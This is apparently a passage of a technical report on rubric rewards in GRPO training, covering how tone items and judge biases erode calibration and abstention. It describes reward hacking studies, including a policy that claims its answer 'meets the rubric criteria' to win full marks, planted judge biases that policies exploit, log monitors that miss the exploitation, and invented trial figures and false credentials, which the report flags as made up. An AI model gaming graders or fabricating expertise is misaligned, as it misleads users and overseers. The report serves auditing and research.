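The mean reward is 0.40 and the population standard deviation is 0.10, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give about ±0.87. All four responses are wrong and equally complete, so the update depends only on tone, and training makes two wrong answers more likely because they sound sure. If all four had been right, the rewards would have been 1.0 and 0.8, and the advantages would still have been +1 and −1.

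Without the tone item, all four responses would have scored the same. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to training, so these responses produce an update only because of the tone item.

The update is also strong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are either right or wrong, a GRPO update equals the contrast between right and wrong responses multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ responses are right. The same formula applies here if $k$ counts firm responses, because the group has only two reward levels. With two firm responses out of four, the multiplier is 0.5, which is its maximum and the same as for a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

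#### How often groups tie on content

If each response is right with probability $p$, the responses in a group of $G$ are all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small Llama model. On average, 59% of groups of four would tie, as would 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen. Tied groups have no effect in ordinary mathematics training. If a tone item were added, any tied group whose responses varied in tone would train the policy on tone alone.

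Groups scored on many content items should tie less often, so these percentages don't apply to a medical rubric. An auditor can count the ties by scoring sample groups without the tone items. The count may change during training. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of tied groups rose as the policy mastered more problems. If the same happened here, a tone item would account for a growing share of the updates.

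### Why a smaller weight may not help

A rubric author worried about a tone item might cut its weight from 2 to 0.2. The total weight is then 8.2, and the four wrong responses score 0.390 if firm and 0.366 if hedged. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.024, but the standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. In practice, software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages would shrink if the weight were tiny enough for that constant to matter.

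A lower weight does help when the responses differ in content. Suppose all four responses are complete, but two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one firm and one hedged response.

| Response | Advantage, tone weight 2 | Advantage, tone weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, firm | +1.30 | +1.04 |
| Right, hedged | +0.56 | +0.96 |
| Wrong, firm | −0.56 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, hedged | −1.30 | −1.04 |

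The advantage a response gains by being firm falls from 0.74 to 0.08. This is because the division rescales the whole group's update but preserves the relative weights of the rewards, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains. Cutting the tone item's weight therefore reduces the effect of tone where the policy is sometimes right, but not where it is always wrong.

Training experiments with other rewards that are easy to learn also suggest caution about relying on weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and they saw a clear effect only at 0.25. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model trained on the reweighted medical rubric scored 25.3 on criteria that physicians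 had written, compared with 26.0 with the original weights and 54.1 for the untrained model. Neither experiment involved a tone item, but a confident tone is probably at least as easy to learn as a short answer.

### GRPO variants that avoid the problem

The tied group gets full-sized advantages because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rubric studies often keep this step, including *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. An auditor should therefore ask whether a training team's version of GRPO includes it.

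*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions whose rewards hardly vary. In the tied group, the advantages are then ±0.10 with a tone weight of 2 and ±0.012 with a weight of 0.2, so reducing the weight has the intended effect. RLOO, an older method, compares each response with the mean of the others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that its advantages are those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by a constant, which is 4/3 for a group of four. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises advantages globally instead of within each group, which should also keep a small difference small if other groups in the batch vary more.

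With all of these methods, the firm wrong answers still have a positive advantage, so over enough prompts the policy may learn to sound sure.

DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division but discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Filtering on correctness would remove the tied group. But a team that adapted DAPO to rubrics might filter on total reward instead, and the difference in tone would then keep the group in training.

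GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. If tone had its own reward, a lower weight would reduce its influence even in a tied group.

Leaving out the division has drawbacks. When Liu and colleagues tried it with a small model that had to call software tools, none of the model's outputs followed the required format, compared with 76% under standard GRPO. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, standard GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. If the only concern is one tone item, removing the item is simpler than changing the algorithm.

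### Testing the assumptions

The calculations so far assume that the judge gives the tone points to every firm answer and no hedged ones, but real judges are less consistent. If a judge passed 90% of firm answers and 40% of hedged ones, a firm answer would earn 1.8 tone points on average and a hedged one 0.8. Dropping the hedge would then gain 1 point instead of 2. The guessing threshold in the original example would rise only from 0.3 to 0.32, because a firm guess would still earn 1.8 tone points on average, while an abstention would earn none.

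#### Judges that mark down hedged answers

The calculations also assume that a hedge doesn't affect the correctness points. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with factual questions. The researchers took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content. LLM judges then compared each answer with a reference. The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers.

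| Judge | Right answers passed, plain | Right answers passed, hedged | Wrong answers passed, plain | Wrong answers passed, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge failed about half of the right answers when they contained a hedge. Both judges passed more wrong answers when the hedge was missing. A correctness item can therefore reward firmness even if the rubric has no tone items.

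The size of this hidden reward follows from the pass rates. With $a=5$ and $c=5$, a pass is worth 10 points more than a fail. By leaving out the hedge, a policy that is right half the time would gain about 4.4 points on the correctness item with the smaller judge and about 0.6 with the larger one. Any points from a tone item would be added to these gains.

Lenient marking of wrong answers also lowers the guessing threshold. Under the larger judge, a plain wrong answer would lose about 1.8 points on average instead of 5, because it would pass about a third of the time. A tone item worth 2 points would more than offset this loss, so guessing would raise the expected score at every $p$. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample contained only 156 wrong answers and a judge may be stricter with more obvious errors.

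These judges are from 2024, and the effect was much smaller in the larger model, so a current judge may do better. A team can only find out by running the same comparison on its own judge and prompts. Unlike leaving out a hedge, adding emphasis didn't help. Llama-3-8B passed 90.1% of right answers that contained phrases such as "very confidently", fewer than when the answers were plain. A flat statement would therefore score better than an emphatic one on the correctness item, although emphasis might score better on a decisiveness item.

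#### Items that reward caution

Mahmoud and colleagues note that rubrics can also reward disclaimers, and that a policy can satisfy such items with boilerplate. These items offset a tone item only if one response can't satisfy both. For example, "Yes, it contains a diuretic. Check the leaflet before you take anything else" could earn 2 points for decisiveness and another 3 for advising the user to check, so the policy would lose no points by sounding sure.

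The items conflict only if the words that earn the caution points also lose the tone points. Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for "Says that it is unsure about the brand" and 2 for decisiveness. The hedged answer then scores 1 point more than the firm one, but again at every $p$, so a policy that is right 95% of the time would gain as much from hedging as one that is guessing. If both items were worth 2 points, the two answers would tie.

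Points for abstaining can restore the guessing threshold. If an honest "I don't recognise that brand" earned 2 points, the threshold in the original example would return from 0.3 to 0.5. But when the policy did answer, a firm answer would still earn 2 points more than a hedged one. No fixed bonus for firmness or caution can make the firm answer score higher when the policy is reliable and the hedged answer score higher when it is not. To do that, the points for sounding sure have to depend on whether the answer is right.

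## Recognising lost calibration and suppressed uncertainty

A rubric that gives the same bonus for firmness regardless of how reliable the policy is can do two kinds of damage. The policy may state its claims more confidently without being right more often, so that "I think these tablets contain a diuretic" becomes "These tablets contain a diuretic". Or it may stop abstaining and name an ingredient where it once answered "I don't recognise that brand", even though its behaviour still differs between brands it can identify and brands it can't.

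Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal lost calibration or suppressed uncertainty. Deleting "I think" from an answer doesn't change whether it is correct, and replacing abstentions with guesses can increase the number of correct answers, since some guesses are right.

### Measuring stated confidence

Most calibration measures need a numerical confidence level for each claim. A policy can state one ("80% sure"), or an auditor can convert its hedging words into one. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate the confidence of thousands of sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model on the ratings to do this conversion. The model's ratings typically differed from the human average by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it for a rating.

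*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts claims into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of claims in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the stated confidence in claim $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if not. Lower is better for both. A third measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the stated confidence doesn't help to tell right claims from wrong ones.

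Suppose a policy answers the same 100 questions before and after training and gets 70 right each time. Before training, it gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It hedges the other 50 at 50% confidence and gets 25 right. After training, it gives 90 answers with 90% confidence and gets 65 right, and it hedges only 10 and gets 5 right. The last row of the table describes a policy that also gets 70 right but says "about 70% sure" every time.

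| Policy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 36% | 83% |
| After training | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 7% | 17% |
| Always 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

The ECE after training comes entirely from the confident bin, which holds 90% of the claims. Only 72% of those claims are right instead of 90%, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16. ECE isn't enough by itself because, as the bottom row shows, a policy that gives every answer the same confidence has a perfect ECE if that confidence equals its overall accuracy, even though readers can't tell which answers to check. The Brier score and AUROC both detect this problem.

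The hedge rates are the easiest figures to collect, because the auditor only has to mark each answer right or wrong and count the hedges. The counts for right and wrong answers have to be kept separate. A fall in the overall rate from 50% to 10% would be an improvement if all the remaining hedges were on wrong answers. In the example, however, training removed four-fifths of the hedges on wrong answers, where readers needed them.

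ECE can also fall while an overconfident model becomes more confident, if its accuracy rises faster. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a model that was right 31% of the time before training, with an ECE of 0.53. After training on correctness alone, it was right 44% of the time and its ECE was 0.46. The paper's calibration bias figures imply that average confidence rose from about 84% to 90%, if bias means accuracy minus average confidence, as the signs of the figures suggest. An auditor should therefore report average confidence and accuracy beside the ECE, and use the same questions before and after training, since harder questions raise the ECE of an overconfident model even if its wording stays the same.

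### Measuring whether the policy could still tell

Detecting lost abstention requires a different test set, one with both answerable and unanswerable questions. The auditor records how often the policy declines each kind. Both rates matter, because a policy that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable questions.

A low refusal rate doesn't show whether the policy has lost the ability to recognise doubtful cases or only the habit of mentioning them. Asking the same question repeatedly is one way to find out. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of further answers to the same question that don't contradict it. If a policy writes "The tablets contain a diuretic" and four of ten further answers contradict this, its internal confidence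 is 0.6, however firm the sentence sounds. The method misses stable errors, since a policy that has learned the wrong ingredient may repeat it every time.

Another test is to ask the policy to hedge when it is unsure. When Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, its ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.34 and its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81. The model's weights hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to distinguish some of its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b improved much less, from an ECE of 0.66 to 0.63, so a missing instruction explains little of its problem.

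### How well hedges match confidence in recent models

The models that developers start from hedge poorly even without a tone item. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models not asked to express doubt hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but the AUROC was only 0.56, about the same as in the "after training" row above. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers fell into the study's "assertive" category, so an auditor who searches for words like "definitely" will find very few of the errors.

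The same study included questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as which person or place they were about. When the models attempted an answer instead of asking for clarification, only 27 of their 471 answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

These figures compare hedges with the truth. Liu and Cohan tested whether hedges at least follow the model's internal confidence. A model might use "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", and a reader who knew this could still interpret it. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase, then tested how well that average predicted the confidence behind the same phrase elsewhere. They prompted the models to use at most one such phrase per sentence when uncertain.

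The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average within one dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 with a different dataset. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. "Probably" may therefore express a different level of confidence in a set of medical questions than in a set of history questions. Different phrases also reflected similar average confidence, although the models' confidence in individual tasks generally ranged from near 0 to near 1.

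Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across datasets. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own, and much of the consistency came from the contrast between using a hedge and using none. When they excluded the no-hedge case, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For many models, then, whether a hedge is present may be more informative than how it is worded, and a tone item that removes hedges altogether would remove the more useful signal.

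Models may lose some calibration when they put a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions from another system and asked them to choose a description, such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain", from a fixed list. The models usually repeated their choice when given the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the numerical order, especially when they described a prediction's uncertainty. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though they included GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

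### The missing experiment

These measurements describe finished models and don't show what a tone item contributes. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same prompts and rubrics, with a confidence item in only one run, and then compare calibration. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. Moonshot warned that Kimi K2 may overstate certainty, but gave no such comparison.

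*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, has the closest thing to a hedging penalty in a published reward. It counts the uncertain phrases in a caption, allows a number that depends on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase beyond that, so five excess phrases reduce the reward by 39%. The researchers intended the penalty as a safeguard against models hedging systematically to avoid being marked wrong, which is a real form of reward hacking. They did not tune its strength separately.

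Unlike an item with a fixed weight, the penalty is a multiplier, so dropping excess hedges raises the reward of a good caption more than that of a bad one. Five excess hedges lower a caption's reward by 0.31 if it would have been 0.8, but by only 0.08 if it would have been 0.2. The penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on whether they are justified, so adding a hedge never raises the reward.

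*CalibraRL* (2026) found that removing a penalty for misplaced confidence lowered both average precision and truthfulness. This makes it plausible that incentives for stated confidence affect accuracy as well as wording, but removing that penalty isn't the same as adding a reward for sounding sure.

### Refusals lost in mathematics training

The clearest training evidence is about abstention, and it comes from a reward with no tone item. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO can replace with less compute. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

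Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or fewer. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a board and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the statement that the integers start at 1. A model with standard training assumed there were eighteen integers and answered 37.

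To restore the refusals, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a key fact or making it ambiguous. The table compares standard training with training on this mix.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
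|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model's average refusal rate barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%, when it rose to about 90%. Larger shares reduced accuracy on solvable problems, with Llama's average falling from 36% to 25% when half the problems were unanswerable.

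The two instruction-tuned models often recovered most of their refusals within 50 training steps, and what they learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions. This suggests that they could already recognise many unanswerable questions but that standard training had taught them to answer anyway. However, all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical, so the tests would not have caught a model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions but also declined many answerable ones. In a manual check of the training data, about 13% of o3-mini's sampled modifications failed, so some training problems may have rewarded a refusal where an answer existed.

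The study measured how often the models refused to answer, but not how they worded their answers. It is evidence that the models abstained less, but their wrong answers may have sounded no surer than before.

### A known bias planted in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a judge preference themselves to see how a policy finds and exploits it. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against its rubric, and a second judge checks for a single feature, which raises the reward by 0.5 if present. A tone item has the same structure, since it gives a fixed bonus for a feature regardless of the quality of the content. Because the first judge's score is recorded separately, the researchers could see the reward rise while quality stagnated or fell.

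They tested four features, which were particular words, a fixed layout, self-praise and "tone", by which they meant blessing phrases, such as a polite or reassuring closing, and not confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began. They defined this as the first step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The ranges show how much this step varied across twelve versions of the thresholds.

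| Feature rewarded | HealthBench | VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases ("tone") | 68 (68–79) | not exploited |
| Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 116 (115–161) |
| Fixed layout | not exploited | 301 (301–443) |
| Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 478 (478–492) |

Blessing phrases were the first to spread on HealthBench but did not spread on VerInstruct, probably because a warm closing is common in health advice and rare in a formatting task. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessing phrases, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1.

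Wang and colleagues explain when each feature spread by how often it already accompanied good responses in the first 60 steps. They measured this with an odds ratio, where 1 means no association and values above 1 mean the feature is more common in successful responses. Features with higher ratios spread earlier. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases and 0.57 for self-praise, which tended to appear in place of a good answer until the policy learned to combine the two.

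By this reasoning, a preference for unhedged answers might be easy to find. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The absence of a hedge is therefore more strongly associated with being right than any of the planted features was. Ordinary training on correct answers would favour unhedged statements from the start, and a rubric item rewarding a confident tone would strengthen that preference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ and Wang and colleagues' pattern rests on a handful of runs.

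A smaller bonus delayed exploitation without preventing it. For certain words on HealthBench, a bonus of 1.0 led to exploitation at step 70, 0.5 at step 91, and 0.3 at step 133. An auditor who lowers a tone item's weight and runs a short trial might therefore stop before exploitation appears.

The researchers also tried to detect exploitation from the training logs alone. A monitor that read three examples at each of 16 fixed steps did not flag the blessing phrases. An agent that could compare early and late responses and count recurring phrases estimated that the exploitation began at step 75, only seven steps late. A single friendly closing looks harmless, so the problem is visible only as a trend. Missing hedges would probably be even harder to spot in single responses, because there is no phrase to notice.

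### Reward models that favoured confidence

The preference for confident wording predates rubrics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the chat model on the reward model's scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. It also found that models stated more confidence after RLHF than before. The reward model's preference is therefore a plausible cause of the chat model's overconfidence.

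Later reward models have a similar bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a sound reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one. All the reward models in the study scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

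The study also describes a correction that uses a probe for expressed uncertainty in the reward model. After the correction, reward models that ranked the unhedged answers correctly preferred direct answers, and those that ranked them wrongly preferred uncertain ones. The bias is therefore avoidable in learned scorers. A rubric judge might behave differently because it works from written criteria, but the judges that failed correct answers for containing "I'm not sure" had much the same weakness.

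### Other explanations for overconfidence

Overconfidence after rubric training doesn't prove that a tone item caused it, because the model may have been overconfident since pretraining, when it learned to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. The markup that separates the turns of a conversation added another 2.7%. Much of the overconfidence in these models therefore arose after pretraining.

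*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for Qwen3. The study evaluated 80 models on multiple-choice questions and compared versions of Qwen3 with and without post-training. Post-training improved calibration for all three measures of confidence (token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words), and the model's reasoning mode improved it further. Both results may hold, since post-training recipes differ between developers. A base model may also be bad at following instructions to express its confidence, which would make it a poor baseline. Neither study supports a general rule that post-training makes models overconfident, so an auditor needs calibration measurements of the particular model before rubric training starts.

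Rewards for correctness alone are a stronger rival explanation. If an error scores no lower than an abstention, the guessing threshold is zero, so a model should always answer, even without a tone item. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) identifies this case with ordinary training on checkable answers. Shi and colleagues' models faced this incentive, which explains their lost refusals without any preference for tone.

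The lack of a penalty for errors doesn't explain lost hedges so easily, because a fair judge gives hedged and firm answers the same correctness points. A tone item rewards the policy for dropping hedges, and so does a judge that marks hedged answers down. If refusals disappear but hedges on wrong answers remain, the likely cause is the lack of a penalty for errors. If hedges disappear from right and wrong answers alike, the tone items and the judge are worth checking. This pattern isn't proof, because plain wording is associated with right answers, so a correctness reward could also gradually reduce hedging.

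Training of any kind can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with the trait it was meant to teach. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. This may not show that rewarding a model's manner harms its accuracy, because Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that fine-tuning on examples with a neutral tone also made models less reliable. They attribute the decline to a mismatch between the training examples and the tests, and report that training on suitable tasks improved both empathy and reliability on those tasks.

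Both studies concern warmth rather than confidence, but the dispute applies to any test of a tone item. Comparing the trained policy with the untrained one would mix the item's effect with the effects of everything else in training. Isolating the item's effect requires a comparison with a second run that uses the same prompts, judge and number of updates, and leaves out only that item.

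## Recognising invented details, citations and credentials

Deleting "I think" from an answer makes it firmer without changing its factual claims. A rubric item such as "sounds like an expert" can change the claims too, because a policy can sound like an expert by supplying details that only an expert would know, and it can invent those details if it hasn't learned them.

### One answer in three versions

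Exact figures, named studies and years of practice are fairly good signs of expertise in people because they take effort to acquire. A pharmacist who quotes the result of a trial has probably read about it. A language model can write "4.7 mmHg" as easily as "a little", so the figure is much weaker evidence that the model has a source for it.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Lisinopril is a common blood-pressure drug. The three answers below give the same main fact and advice. The trial, its figures and the medical career are invented for this example.

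| Version | Answer | What a "sounds expert" item would credit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril. I can't say by how much in your case. Ask your pharmacist first." | little, and a strict judge may fail it for the second sentence |
| Over-specific | "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of lisinopril by 4.7 mmHg, as Hartmann's 2019 trial of 2,318 patients showed. Ask your pharmacist first." | the decimal, the named trial and the number of patients |
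| Falsely credentialed | "In my twenty years as a cardiologist, I have often seen ibuprofen weaken the effect of lisinopril. Ask your pharmacist first." | the career and the cases |

A judge that has only the text can't look up Hartmann's trial. A reference answer may not help either. If it states that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, the over-specific answer is consistent with it, and the judge has no reason to object to the figure. The false career is easier to detect, since no language model has practised medicine for twenty years. But a judge will only mark the answer down for this if an item or instruction requires it, and "sounds like an expert" encourages the judge to reward the claim instead.

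The points show how good the judge would have to be. Suppose an expertise item gives $d$ points for the invented detail, another item deducts $c$ points for a false statement, and the judge recognises the invention with probability $q$. Adding the detail then changes the expected points by

$$d - qc.$$

With $d=2$ and $c=5$, inventing a detail raises the expected score if the judge catches fewer than 40% of inventions. If the rubric has no deductions, inventing a detail always raises the expected score.

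A more precise claim sounds better but is less likely to be true. Suppose the policy has learned only that the effect lies between 2 and 7 mmHg, with every value equally likely. Answering "between 2 and 7" would be right, while "4.7" would be right to the decimal place about one time in fifty.

An auditor can often expose an invented detail by repeating the question, as in the earlier test of internal confidence. The trial may be attributed to Hartmann in one answer and to someone else in the next. To measure how much such a detail adds to the score, the auditor can remove it and score the answer again (the deletion test described in a later section).

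### Longer answers with more errors

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what a model learns to add to its answers when it is trained on a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical prompts, using the stronger of their two judges to provide the reward. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

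The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the correctness scale, a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. The trained model's score fell from just below 5 to halfway between 5 and 3.

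The composition of the rubrics is a likely explanation. As noted earlier, 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based items and only 8.6% on absence-based items, which check for correctness or for something left out. Nearly half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as a statement that plasma volume rises faster than red cell mass in pregnancy. During training, the share of presence-based items that the model satisfied, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

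That small loss combines two opposite changes. Satisfaction rose by 2.9 points on items that test whether the content is correct, but fell by 6.3 points on items that forbid something. Mahmoud and colleagues give a ban on fabricating eligibility criteria as their example of a forbidding item.

#### More claims at a similar error rate

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It also contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones, although the researchers don't print a count. They compared answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training, because hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would have made comparisons between different prompts misleading. Answers that satisfied more presence-based items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated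 to the number of items satisfied (−0.01).

So the extra errors seem to have come from making more claims, not from a higher error rate. Readers are still worse off. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 28 claims contains almost three. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free answer falls from 35% to 5%. An auditor who reports only the error rate would miss this difference.

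These results are correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they did not train a second model on rubrics with more absence-based items, which would have tested their explanation directly. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced (76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based), and found smaller losses of 0.42 points for correctness and 0.24 overall. But the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases, so the smaller losses don't show that training on balanced rubrics does less harm.

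The study doesn't isolate tone either. The nearest category, style and communication, held 11.3% of the weight. Satisfaction in that category rose by only 5.7 points, and its correlation with incorrect claims was 0.07. The published example of a style item rewards plain language without jargon, which is nearly the opposite of sounding like a specialist. "Sounds like an expert" is a presence-based item that a policy can satisfy by adding details, so similar effects would not be surprising, but this study doesn't demonstrate them.

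#### What a better judge can fix

The medical model's overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge therefore prevents much of the damage, but rubric-free judges still preferred the untrained model in all four runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 verdicts in which a training judge gave credit but all three frontier models did not. In 21.1% of these cases, the judge had accepted text on the right topic without checking for the exact claim. In another 17.9%, it had credited a claim that the response never made. A judge that makes the first error would accept Hartmann's trial for an item like "Supports the answer with trial evidence", since the sentence is clearly about a trial. The stronger judge made far fewer of these errors, but they were of much the same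 kinds.

### Claims to have met the rubric

A policy can also make false claims about its own answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* concerned content that the policy added, whereas Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe a policy that earned points for content that was missing. (This is a different team from the one that planted biases in a judge.) The policy trained on science questions in three stages:

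1. A larger model saw each question with its rubric and wrote sample answers. Its instructions were to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric.
2. The policy learned to imitate these answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning.
3. The policy then trained on rubric rewards with a variant of GRPO. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave a true-or-false verdict for each item and no explanation.

After 600 steps of the third stage, the policy often described an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks. A policy trained with another method wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

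The researchers searched 4,096 responses from this step for claims that the response was correct or met the rubric, and flagged 3,082 (75.2%). The same judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content item. A final check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

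| Stage of scoring | Mean score of all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The other 1,014 responses kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost an average of about 0.57. Before the regrading, all eight responses in 41.2% of the groups had received full marks, so only another part of the reward, such as a length penalty, could separate them.

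#### Where the claims came from

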